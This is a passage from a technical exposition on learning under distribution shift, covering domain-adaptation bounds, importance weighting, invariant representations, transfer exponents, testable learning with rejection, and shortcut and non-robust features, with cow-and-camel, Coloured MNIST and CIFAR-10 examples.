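The proof applies the triangle inequality twice. If $h$ is wrong on an input, then either $h^*$ is wrong there too or the two disagree. And where they disagree, one of them must be wrong. So

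$$\begin{aligned} R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h) &\le R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h^*) + D_{\text{test}}(h, h^*) \\ &\le R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h^*) + D_{\text{train}}(h, h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \\ &\le R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h^*) + R_{P_{\text{train}}}(h^*) + R_{P_{\text{train}}}(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \\ &= R_{P_{\text{train}}}(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda. \end{aligned}$$

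The middle step moves from the test distribution to the training distribution, and the divergence is the price of that move.

Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the shape-only and background-only classifiers. They disagree on cows on sand and camels on grass, which make up 5% of the training images and 95% of the test images, so half the divergence is 0.90. The shape-only classifier makes no errors on either distribution, so $\lambda = 0$. For the background-only classifier the bound is

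$$0.05 + 0.90 + 0 = 0.95,$$

which is exactly its test error. For the shape-only classifier the bound is $0 + 0.90 + 0 = 0.90$, although its test error is zero. The divergence is a property of the whole class, so the bound adds the same 0.90 to every classifier's training error.

An engineer can estimate the training error from the labelled sample and the divergence from unlabelled inputs. With two classifiers and 10,000 images from each distribution, counting disagreements gives each disagreement rate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. For infinite classes, the estimate is reliable if the VC dimension is finite. Finding the pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most can take too long, so Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The engineer cannot estimate $\lambda$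 without test labels. In the cows and camels example, we know that $\lambda$ is zero only because we stipulated that the shape always gives the right answer.

The divergence also grows with the class. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains a network that recognises whether an MRI image came from the old scanners or the new one, and also a classifier that always answers "old". The two agree on every image from the old scanners and disagree on every image from the new one, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous. This holds even if every diagnostic classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ works equally well on both the old and new scanners. Large networks can detect very slight differences between image sources, so the bound will often be vacuous for them.

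Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalised the divergence to losses other than the zero-one loss. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\text{disc}_\ell = \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[\ell(h(x), h'(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[\ell(h(x), h'(x))]\big|.$$

For the zero-one loss this is half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, and for the squared loss it applies to regression. They also took a different route through the triangle inequality. If $h^*_{\text{train}}$ and $h^*_{\text{test}}$ are the best classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ on each distribution, their proof gives

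$$R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h) \le R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h^*_{\text{test}}) + D_{\text{train}}(h, h^*_{\text{train}}) + \text{disc}_\ell + D_{\text{test}}(h^*_{\text{train}}, h^*_{\text{test}}).$$

Suppose there is no shift, but the labels are noisy and the best classifier has an error of 10%. If ERM finds that classifier, this bound gives the correct 10%, whereas the earlier one gives $0.10 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.30$ because $\lambda$ adds the 10% error twice more. In other problems the earlier bound is tighter. Both contain terms that depend on the test labels, and later refinements have not removed this dependence. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, use a divergence that counts only disagreements involving the classifier in question, but their bound retains $\lambda$, and they note that computing it requires test labels.

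### Why no algorithm can avoid both terms

The bound holds for any classifier, including one that ERM picks without looking at the test inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even an algorithm that uses those inputs cannot, in general, guarantee low test error unless both the divergence and $\lambda$ are small. This is true even under covariate shift, where $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same.

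Their basic construction uses evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. Training inputs come only from the six odd points, all labelled 0, and test inputs come only from the six even points. The class $\mathcal{H}$ contains the thresholds that predict 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree on the points between their cuts. Because odd and even points alternate, the numbers of each between any two cuts differ by at most one. Half the divergence is therefore 1/6. With $N$ odd and $N$ even points it is $1/N$, so we can make it as small as we like.

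Suppose every even point has the label 0 in world A and the label 1 in world B. In both worlds the learner receives the same data, made up of odd points labelled 0 and even points without labels. Any answer it gives for an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its test error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. More data of the same kind doesn't help, even though in each world some threshold labels every test point correctly.

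Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no input has one label in training and another in use. It holds only because the two distributions have no inputs in common, but the argument would still work if each even point had a tiny probability in training, provided the sample was too small to be likely to contain one. The worlds differ in $\lambda$, which is 0 in world A and 5/6 in world B, where every threshold that gets more even points right also gets more odd points wrong. For the classifier that always predicts 0, the bound in world B is $0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1$, which again equals its test error. So covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough to guarantee a low test error without a small $\lambda$.

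Covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ are not enough either. The proof again uses thresholds, but the cows and camels show the same ambiguity. Suppose every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, and the test images reverse this. In one world the labels 1 and 0 mean "cow" and "camel", and in the other they mean "pasture" and "desert". Both worlds have the same labelled training images and the same unlabelled test images. In each world $\lambda = 0$, because either the shape-only or the background-only classifier is always right. These two classifiers disagree on every test image, so one labelled test image would show which is right, but without one a learner's test errors in the two worlds again add up to 100%.

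If the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small, the bound guarantees that plain ERM will do well, even without covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is in this sense irrelevant, which seems too strong as a general verdict because their theorems concern the worst case for a learner with no other knowledge. Still, covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it looks, because it links the two distributions only through inputs that occur in both, and two photographs are almost never identical pixel for pixel. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even with strong further assumptions, the number of examples needed under covariate shift grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of their settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs.

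### Importance weighting

Covariate shift is more useful when the training data cover every kind of test input and there are plenty of them. Importance weighting then multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

The expected weighted loss on the training distribution equals the test risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[w(x)\,\ell(h(x), y)] = \sum_{x, y} p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(h(x), y) = \sum_{x, y} p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(h(x), y) = R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h).$$

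The last step needs covariate shift, because it uses the same $p(y \mid x)$ for both distributions. The cancellation also needs overlap, meaning that $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ must be positive wherever $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is.

In the original cow and camel data, 5% of the training images have the unusual background. Those images get a weight of $0.95/0.05 = 19$, and all others get a weight of $1/19$. The background-only classifier then has a weighted training error of $0.05 \times 19 = 0.95$, which equals its true test error, and the shape-only classifier still has a weighted training error of zero.

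The cost is variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), analyse it through the second moment of the weights. Weights always average 1 over the training distribution, so their variance is $\mathbb{E}[w^2] - 1$. For the cows and camels,

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 0.05 \times 19^2 + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{19^2} \approx 18.05.$$

Dividing the sample size by this number gives a rough effective sample size. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes this connection precise for weights learned by a network. Here, the 10,000 images have an effective sample size of about 550, slightly more than the roughly 500 images with unusual backgrounds.

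For a finite class with largest weight $M$, Cortes and colleagues show that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every classifier satisfies

$$R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h) \le \hat{R}_w(h) + \frac{2M(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta))}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta))}{n}},$$

where $\hat{R}_w(h)$ is the weighted training error. With a million classifiers, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the two added terms come to 27 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the i.i.d. bound. With a million images they shrink to 2.5 points. More training data therefore do improve the guarantee for the test distribution, which they could never do for unweighted ERM. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is real and not an artefact of the proof.

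Very large weights are harmless if they are rare enough. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (Shalizi, 2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. The density ratio has no upper limit, but $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is only $e^{0.0025} \approx 1.0025$. The spread matters more than the mean, because $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is infinite if the training distribution's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times that of the test distribution. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, the weighted learner's error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples when the ratio of standard deviations was 0.3, but it learned quickly when the ratio was 0.75.

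Small shifts in many independent features combine into a large shift, because the second moments of the features' weights multiply. If 1,000 independent features each shift by 0.05, as in Shalizi's example, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is about 12. With 10,000 features it is about 70 billion. *Stratified Learning* (2021) gives this growth in variance as a motivation for its proposal to group examples instead of weighting them individually. All these calculations also assume that the correct weights are known. Shalizi points out that estimating them is about as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard in high dimensions.

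The method fails without overlap. If every training image has the usual background and every test image has the unusual one, every training image gets a weight of zero. The weighted error is then zero for all classifiers, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

Mansour and colleagues proposed instead choosing the weights to minimise the discrepancy between the reweighted training inputs and the test inputs. This requires no density estimate, and the weights need to balance the two samples only on the regions where classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can disagree. But if such a region contains 30% of the test inputs and no training inputs, the discrepancy cannot fall below 0.30.

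Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples, one in which this kind of reweighting makes ERM succeed and one in which it makes ERM fail. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have the label 0, and all others have the label 1. The test inputs all lie above 0.9. ERM chooses among thresholds that predict 1 below a cut and 0 above it. A cut at 0.7 misclassifies the top 10% of training inputs, while a cut at 1 misclassifies the 20% labelled 0, so ERM chooses 0.7 and predicts 0 for every test input. Reweighting puts all the weight on training inputs above 0.9, which have the label 1, so it moves the cut to 1 and predicts 1 for every test input.

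| True label of the test inputs | Test error of ERM | Test error after reweighting | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.1 |

Half the divergence is 0.9 in both cases and $\lambda$ is small in both, so neither quantity can be used to predict which method will do better. Covariate shift holds only when the test label is 1, so the example does not contradict the importance-weighting identity, but the learner cannot check whether covariate shift holds. If the training inputs above 0.9 are all at odd points and the test inputs are all at even points, covariate shift holds in both cases. This proves that covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ are not enough.

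(Reweighting has a separate weakness in large networks: one that fits every training example has no training errors left to reweight.)

### Matching representations can raise the test error

A network can also be trained to reduce the divergence by changing its representation. Domain-adversarial training, which Ajakan and colleagues proposed in 2014 and Ganin and Lempitsky in 2015, uses two networks. The first learns a representation from which a last layer can predict the training labels, and the second learns to predict from that representation whether an input came from the training or the test distribution. The first is also trained to increase the second's error. If this succeeds, the training error and the divergence between the represented inputs are both small, and $\lambda$ is the only term in the bound that may still be large.

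Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that $\lambda$ can grow in the process. In their example, training inputs lie between $-1$ and 0 and have the label 1 above $-1/2$. Test inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have the label 1 below $3/2$. The classifier that predicts 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ is always right, so $\lambda = 0$ if $\mathcal{H}$ contains intervals. Suppose the representation adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Both sets of inputs then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence is zero. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in training and to the lower half in the test. For every classifier that uses this representation, the training and test errors add up to 100%, so a classifier that is always right in training is always wrong in the test, and $\lambda$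 has risen from 0 to 1.

Such a representation is a choice that training may or may not make. If the labels have different frequencies in the two distributions, though, trouble is unavoidable. Suppose half the training patients are ill and 90% of the test patients are. Under a perfectly matched representation, any classifier predicts "ill" equally often for both groups. If it does so for 50% of patients, it misses at least 40% of the test group, and if it does so for 90%, it wrongly flags at least 40% of the training group. In general the two errors must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind that also covers imperfect matching,

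$$R_{P_{\text{train}}}(h) + R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h) \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y) - d_{JS}(\phi)\big)^2,$$

where $d_{JS}(Y)$ and $d_{JS}(\phi)$ are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two label distributions and between the two distributions of representations. The inequality applies when the labels differ at least as much as the representations. It is quite loose: for the patients it guarantees only about 7 points.

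In 2019 they also trained small domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three datasets with different digit frequencies, made up of handwritten and street-number digits. Test accuracy rose sharply within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept rising. Later methods perform better on standard benchmarks, as Wang and Mao reported of their own method in 2024. But the lower bound applies to networks of any size, so a better network cannot remove the conflict between matched representations and unequal label frequencies.

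### Transfer exponents

The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is symmetric, but transfer often isn't. A classifier that works on animals from a whole country should also work on one farm in it, while success on the farm may mean little for the country. Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), therefore ask directly how large the test error can be when the training error is small. If the best classifier makes no errors, the condition is that for some constant $C$ every $h \in \mathcal{H}$ satisfies

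$$R_{P_{\text{test}}}(h)^{\rho} \le C\, R_{P_{\text{train}}}(h).$$

The smallest such $\rho$ is the transfer exponent. In noisy problems, the condition uses the excess over the best classifier's risk instead of the risk itself. The shape-only and background-only classifiers satisfy the condition with $\rho = 1$ and $C = 19$. This limits the test error to $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$ for the background-only classifier and to $19 \times 0 = 0$ for the shape-only one. Both bounds equal the actual test errors, whereas the divergence bound for the shape-only classifier was 0.90, too loose to be useful.

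*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets $n$ training examples as worth about $n^{1/\rho}$ examples from the test distribution. At $\rho = 2$, 10,000 training examples are worth about 100 test examples. When $\rho$ is below 1, training examples are worth more than test examples, which can happen if more of them lie near the boundary between the classes. If some classifier is perfect on the training distribution but not on the test distribution, $\rho$ is infinite.

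An infinite exponent does not rule out useful transfer. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study the average error over a population of problems instead of the worst case. Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, with an unknown threshold anywhere in that range. If the training inputs all lie between 1 and 2 or between $-2$ and $-1$, the best possible learner has an average error of 25%. If they also cover the test range except for $-0.5$ to 0.5, the average error falls to about 6%. When the true threshold is at 0, the exponent is infinite in both cases.

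In another example from Dong and colleagues, the test inputs lie on a short line segment, and the learner knows that the class boundary passes through its middle. The learner can therefore locate the boundary from unlabelled test inputs and use a labelled training example to tell which class is on which side. The best learner has zero error, although the divergence and the transfer exponent both suggest that transfer is very hard or impossible. The example avoids the impossibility theorems by adding knowledge of how the test inputs relate to their labels. Dong and colleagues recognise that, in practice, such knowledge is hard to find and to verify.

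Recent work on regression has refined these measures of overlap. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) shows that the older exponents can fail to give the best achievable rate of learning when inputs lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) replaces the single exponent with a transfer function, and the point where this function becomes infinite determines the rate. The theory also covers inputs with unlimited range. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that, for estimating averages under the test distribution, a smooth relation between inputs and outcomes cannot make up for poor overlap, however many bounded derivatives it has.

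### Learners that may refuse to predict

All the algorithms so far must return a classifier however different the test inputs look. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow the learner to refuse. It receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and either rejects or returns a classifier. With high probability, two conditions must hold:

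- If the learner returns a classifier, its test error is at most $\varepsilon$. When no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is perfect on both distributions, the limit becomes a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$.
- If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner does not reject.

The test inputs can be arbitrary. In principle, a learner could estimate the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence and reject when it is large, but the known algorithms for computing it take exponential time even for linear classifiers. Klivans and colleagues instead compare moments, which are averages of products of input features. If the moments of the test inputs up to some degree are close to those of the training distribution, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. Otherwise it rejects.

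This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Take the shape $s$ and the background $b$ from the cow and camel example, each $+1$ or $-1$. Their separate averages are zero in both training and test, so a learner that compared only these would notice nothing. But the squared difference is

$$(s - b)^2 = 2 - 2sb,$$

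and the average of $sb$ is $0.9$ in training and $-0.9$ in the test. Comparing this one moment exposes the change in how often the two classifiers disagree. The learner would then reject, although the shape-only classifier would have been perfect. The second condition permits such false alarms, since it protects only against rejecting when nothing has changed.

For more complicated functions, the proof needs two polynomials, one always below the true function and one always above it, whose average squared gap on the training distribution is small. Such pairs exist for linear classifiers, decision trees and some other simple classes when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform over strings of $\pm 1$. Other classes are much harder to learn with a valid option to refuse. For convex sets in $d$ dimensions, it takes time at least $2^{cd}$ for some constant $c > 0$, while ordinary learning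 takes time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt{d}}$.

The error bound still depends on $\lambda$ when the learner can refuse. In the construction with odd and even points, the training and test inputs look almost alike, so a learner may accept the test inputs, but in world B $\lambda$ is close to 1, so the guarantee is empty. Klivans and colleagues prove that every algorithm of this kind must allow for an error proportional to $\lambda$.

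*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for regression, including some simple classes of neural network. When the training inputs are bounded, these algorithms run about as fast as the best known ones for learning without shift. A related approach, PQ learning, lets the learner abstain on individual test inputs but requires it to answer on most inputs from the training distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that rejecting a whole test set and abstaining input by input are equally hard if the algorithm must work for every training distribution. Under standard beliefs about computational hardness, efficient algorithms therefore need assumptions about the training distribution even for linear classifiers.

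When the labels are noisy, it is less clear what error to demand. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (November 2026) points out that known hardness results for ordinary noisy learning concern a stricter target than the $\lambda$-based one, so they do not carry over to it. The paper proposes a new target based on multiaccuracy, which requires a predictor's errors to be uncorrelated with every function in a chosen class, and proves that meeting this target is at least as hard as ordinary noisy learning. The efficient algorithms still cover only simple classes and well-behaved training inputs, so there is not yet a guarantee of this kind for an image classifier that detects a harmful shift and refuses to answer.

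## When the best predictor on the training distribution uses unstable features

In the cow and camel example, shape fully determines the label, so the background adds no information beyond shape. In many real problems, the stable features don't fully determine the label. A shortcut can then add information, and ERM will use it even with unlimited training data and a perfect optimiser.

### What log-loss rewards

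Suppose a network outputs a probability $q$ that the label is 1. Its log-loss is $-\log q$ if the label turns out to be 1 and $-\log(1-q)$ if it does not. (The logistic loss is the same thing written in terms of the score.) If a fraction $p$ of the training distribution's examples with input $x$ have the label 1, the expected loss on that input is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Its derivative, $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$. A flexible enough network can reach this minimum at every input, so the predictor with the lowest risk, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution, outputs $p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$. ERM approaches this predictor as the sample grows. Squared loss has the same minimiser. The derivation does not depend on which features make $p$ high or low, or on whether their relation to the label will last.

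Take two equally common classes, $y = \pm 1$, and two cues, shape $s$ and colour $c$. Shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 90% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. By Bayes' rule, their log-odds add:

$$\log\frac{p(y=1 \mid s, c)}{p(y=-1 \mid s, c)} = s\log\frac{0.75}{0.25} + c\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 1.10\,s + 2.20\,c.$$

The colour term is always larger, so the best predictor follows colour on every object. Shape only changes its confidence. Now let the colour relation reverse, so that colour matches the label 10% of the time:

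| | Share of training objects | Accuracy in training | Share after reversal | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 70% | 96% | 30% | 25% |
| Shape and colour disagree | 30% | 75% | 70% | 4% |
| All objects | 100% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

A predictor that uses only shape is 75% accurate in both settings, but ERM rejects it because its training log-loss is 0.56, twice the 0.28 of the best predictor. After the reversal, the predictor that was best in training has a log-loss of 1.70, which is worse than the 0.69 from assigning each label a probability of 50%.

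Unlike the shift in the cow and camel example, this one changes $p(y \mid x)$. An object with $s = 1$ and $c = -1$ has label 1 with probability 25% in training and 96% after the reversal. This shift isn't a covariate shift, so weighting the training inputs by their density ratio would not correct for it.

The damage also depends on colour being the stronger cue. If shape were right 95% of the time, its log-odds would be 2.94 and the best predictor would follow shape, with or without the reversal. If shape were a perfect cue, its log-odds would be infinite and the best predictor would ignore colour, so a network that still used the background must do so for some other reason.

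### Coloured MNIST

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset called Coloured MNIST, with nearly the same numbers, to test a training method called invariant risk minimisation. They labelled the handwritten digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second, and 10% in the test set.

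ERM pools the two training sets, so colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. The log-odds of a correct prediction from colour are 1.73, well above the 1.10 for a classifier that identifies every digit correctly.

| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Perfect digit reader (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained by ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
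| Network trained by ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ERM network's training score is above the 85% that the best predictor would achieve on fresh images, which suggests that the network also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test score is above 10%, so it does not follow colour on every image. The failure follows from the probabilities, so a much larger network than those used in 2019 would have the same target if it were trained the same way.

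The best predictor uses colour only because colour depends on the label *after* the random flips. A perfect digit reader gets every flipped label wrong, and colour reveals most of those flips. If colour had depended on the digit before the flips, it would have added nothing to a perfect reading of the digit.

How often real labels behave like this depends on where they come from. When people label photographs by looking at them, the photograph nearly determines the label. But Arjovsky and colleagues also mention X-ray images labelled with the result of a biopsy of the same patient. The X-ray leaves the biopsy result uncertain, so any other clue in the image that correlates with the result can lower the training loss.

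### Causes and effects of the label

A linear model from the same paper shows where such clues can come from. Let $X_1$ be how much a patient drinks, $Y$ the damage to the patient's liver, and $X_2$ the result of a blood test, each measured from its average:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + U, \qquad X_2 = Y + V,$$

where $U$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $V$ has variance 1, and both are independent noise. (The medical reading is only an illustration.) $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$.

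To predict $Y$ from both variables, note that once we know $X_1$, only $U$ is missing. The difference $X_2 - X_1 = U + V$ is a noisy measurement of $U$, and $U$ accounts for a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ of its variance. The best estimate of $U$ is that share of the difference, so

$$\hat{Y} = X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}(X_2 - X_1) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

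Both weights change with $\sigma^2$. At $\sigma^2 = 10$ they are 0.09 for drinking and 0.91 for the blood test, and at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ they are 0.91 for drinking and 0.09 for the blood test. If we regress $Y$ on $X_1$ alone, the weight is $\text{Cov}(X_1, Y)/\text{Var}(X_1) = \sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 1$ in every environment.

At $\sigma^2 = 10$, the two-variable rule has a mean squared error of 0.91, against 10 for the rule that uses only the cause, so it is the better choice if the environment stays the same. But if a clinic then uses it on patients with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, its error is 0.83, while the causal rule's error falls to 0.1. If the laboratory recalibrates the blood test so that every result rises by 20, the two-variable rule's predictions all rise by about 18. The causal rule's predictions are unaffected, though its weight would need to change if something altered how drinking damages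 the liver.

Clinical statisticians face this choice when they select predictors. The Markov blanket of an outcome is a set of variables that, once known, makes all other variables useless for predicting the outcome. In the liver model, the blanket contains both $X_1$ and $X_2$. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one approach that selects predictors from the Markov blanket and another that keeps only the causes of the outcome. ERM with enough data will use the whole blanket, because that gives the lowest error on the training distribution.

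### Selection bias and confounding

A feature can also predict the label when neither causes the other. Suppose cows and camels are each as likely to stand on grass as on sand, but photographers keep every picture of a cow on grass or a camel on sand and only one in nine of the others. In the resulting collection, the background matches the animal 90% of the time. The background's log-odds of 2.20 come entirely from the photographers' choices. This is selection bias, which Arjovsky and colleagues give as the reason most cows in their thought experiment stand in pastures.

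Confounding is another source of unstable features. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) defines a confounder as a variable that causally influences both the feature and the outcome. Suppose a specialist hospital, where most patients are seriously ill, uses a brand of scanner that leaves a faint mark on each image, and a general hospital uses another brand. The mark predicts illness because the hospital influences both the mark and the patient's chance of being ill. If the general hospital buys the specialist hospital's brand of scanner, the mark will also appear on images of mostly healthy patients.

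Confounding makes $p(y \mid x)$ differ from $p(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of the outcome when someone sets the feature to $x$. ERM estimates $p(y \mid x)$. Paul and colleagues point out that minimising average loss cannot distinguish a causal signal from a non-causal one.

### Unstable features under covariate shift alone

In the cases so far, the relation between the whole input and the label, $p(y \mid x)$, has changed or could change. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* whether a representation can contain shortcut features even if $p(y \mid x)$ does not change for any training input. They compared the training distribution with an ideal one in which every label occurs equally often with every value of the shortcut.

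Their analysis uses minimal sufficient statistics. A representation $T(x)$ is sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the whole input does, so that $p(y \mid T(x)) = p(y \mid x)$. It is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient representation, which means that it keeps nothing superfluous. Let $T_{\text{ideal}}$ and $T_{\text{train}}$ be minimal sufficient for the two distributions. The theorem is that under covariate shift alone

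$$H_{\text{train}}(T_{\text{train}} \mid T_{\text{ideal}}) = 0,$$

where the conditional entropy $H$ is zero when the second quantity determines the first. The proof is short. Because $p(y \mid x)$ is the same for both distributions on every training input, $T_{\text{ideal}}$ is sufficient in training too, and a minimal statistic is a function of every sufficient one.

The equation holds only on the training distribution. If every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand, the background is a minimal sufficient statistic for the training data, and the shape determines the background, as the theorem requires. Under the ideal distribution, the background is independent of the shape, and its conditional entropy given the shape is 1 bit. A representation that contains only the background therefore satisfies the theorem but is useless on new combinations of animal and background.

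Zhou and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the training distribution covers every input that the ideal one does. With the original 95% agreement, the training data include cows on sand, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the shape. But photographs never cover all possible inputs, so the corollary offers little protection in practice. The theorem does not determine which sufficient representation training will find, and the paper links ordinary training to minimal representations only under further assumptions.

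Its experiments show that the danger is real for small recurrent networks. The networks had to compute a digit from a sequence of chunks, each with a number at either end. A chunk counted as the second number minus the first, or as zero if that was negative, and the answer was the last digit of the total. In one test, the second number of the *last* chunk was always the larger in training. The networks scored 99.93% on such sequences and 14.68% when the last chunk broke the pattern, even though the other training chunks included many examples of both cases. In another test, every training sequence contained a chunk with a special string of letters, and that chunk alone gave the answer. Accuracy was 100% with the special chunk and 10.26% without it, about the same as guessing.

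### Predictive features that people cannot see

Photographs may also contain predictive features that nobody would think to list. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these alterations change features that do predict the label.

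With labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x + \delta)\Big]$$

is also positive, where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of alterations allowed. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a tiny alteration can reverse its relation to the label. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two kinds, since both lower the loss.

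To test this, they took the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a wrong class for each. They altered each image imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to the chosen class, then labelled it with that class. They trained a new network on this set, which to a person looks like clear pictures with wrong labels, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

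| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class shifted to a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted version is more striking because every image that looks like a dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify unaltered photographs of dogs. The network scored 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also predicts the class of unaltered photographs.

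Robust features explain part of the result with random labels. An alteration towards "cat" may make an image faintly more catlike in ways a person could in principle see, and a network could learn from that trace. Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) trained a linear classifier on only the robust features of the random-label set, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images. The same method scored 6.81%, below chance, with the shifted set, so leaked robust features do not explain the stronger result from that set.

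Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the alterations need not involve predictive features. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but left ten others unaffected. These fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the resulting network scored 2.5% on normal images, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks of the same size. The original team accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that some adversarial examples are flaws of a single network. But they claimed that predictive non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing such flaws would not remove all of it.

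The same reply addresses an objection by Eric Wallace, who suggested that the new network merely copies the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues respond that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network must be copying features. Copying them would not help if they did not predict the labels of normal images. This seems right, and it makes "copying" more another description of the finding than an alternative explanation.

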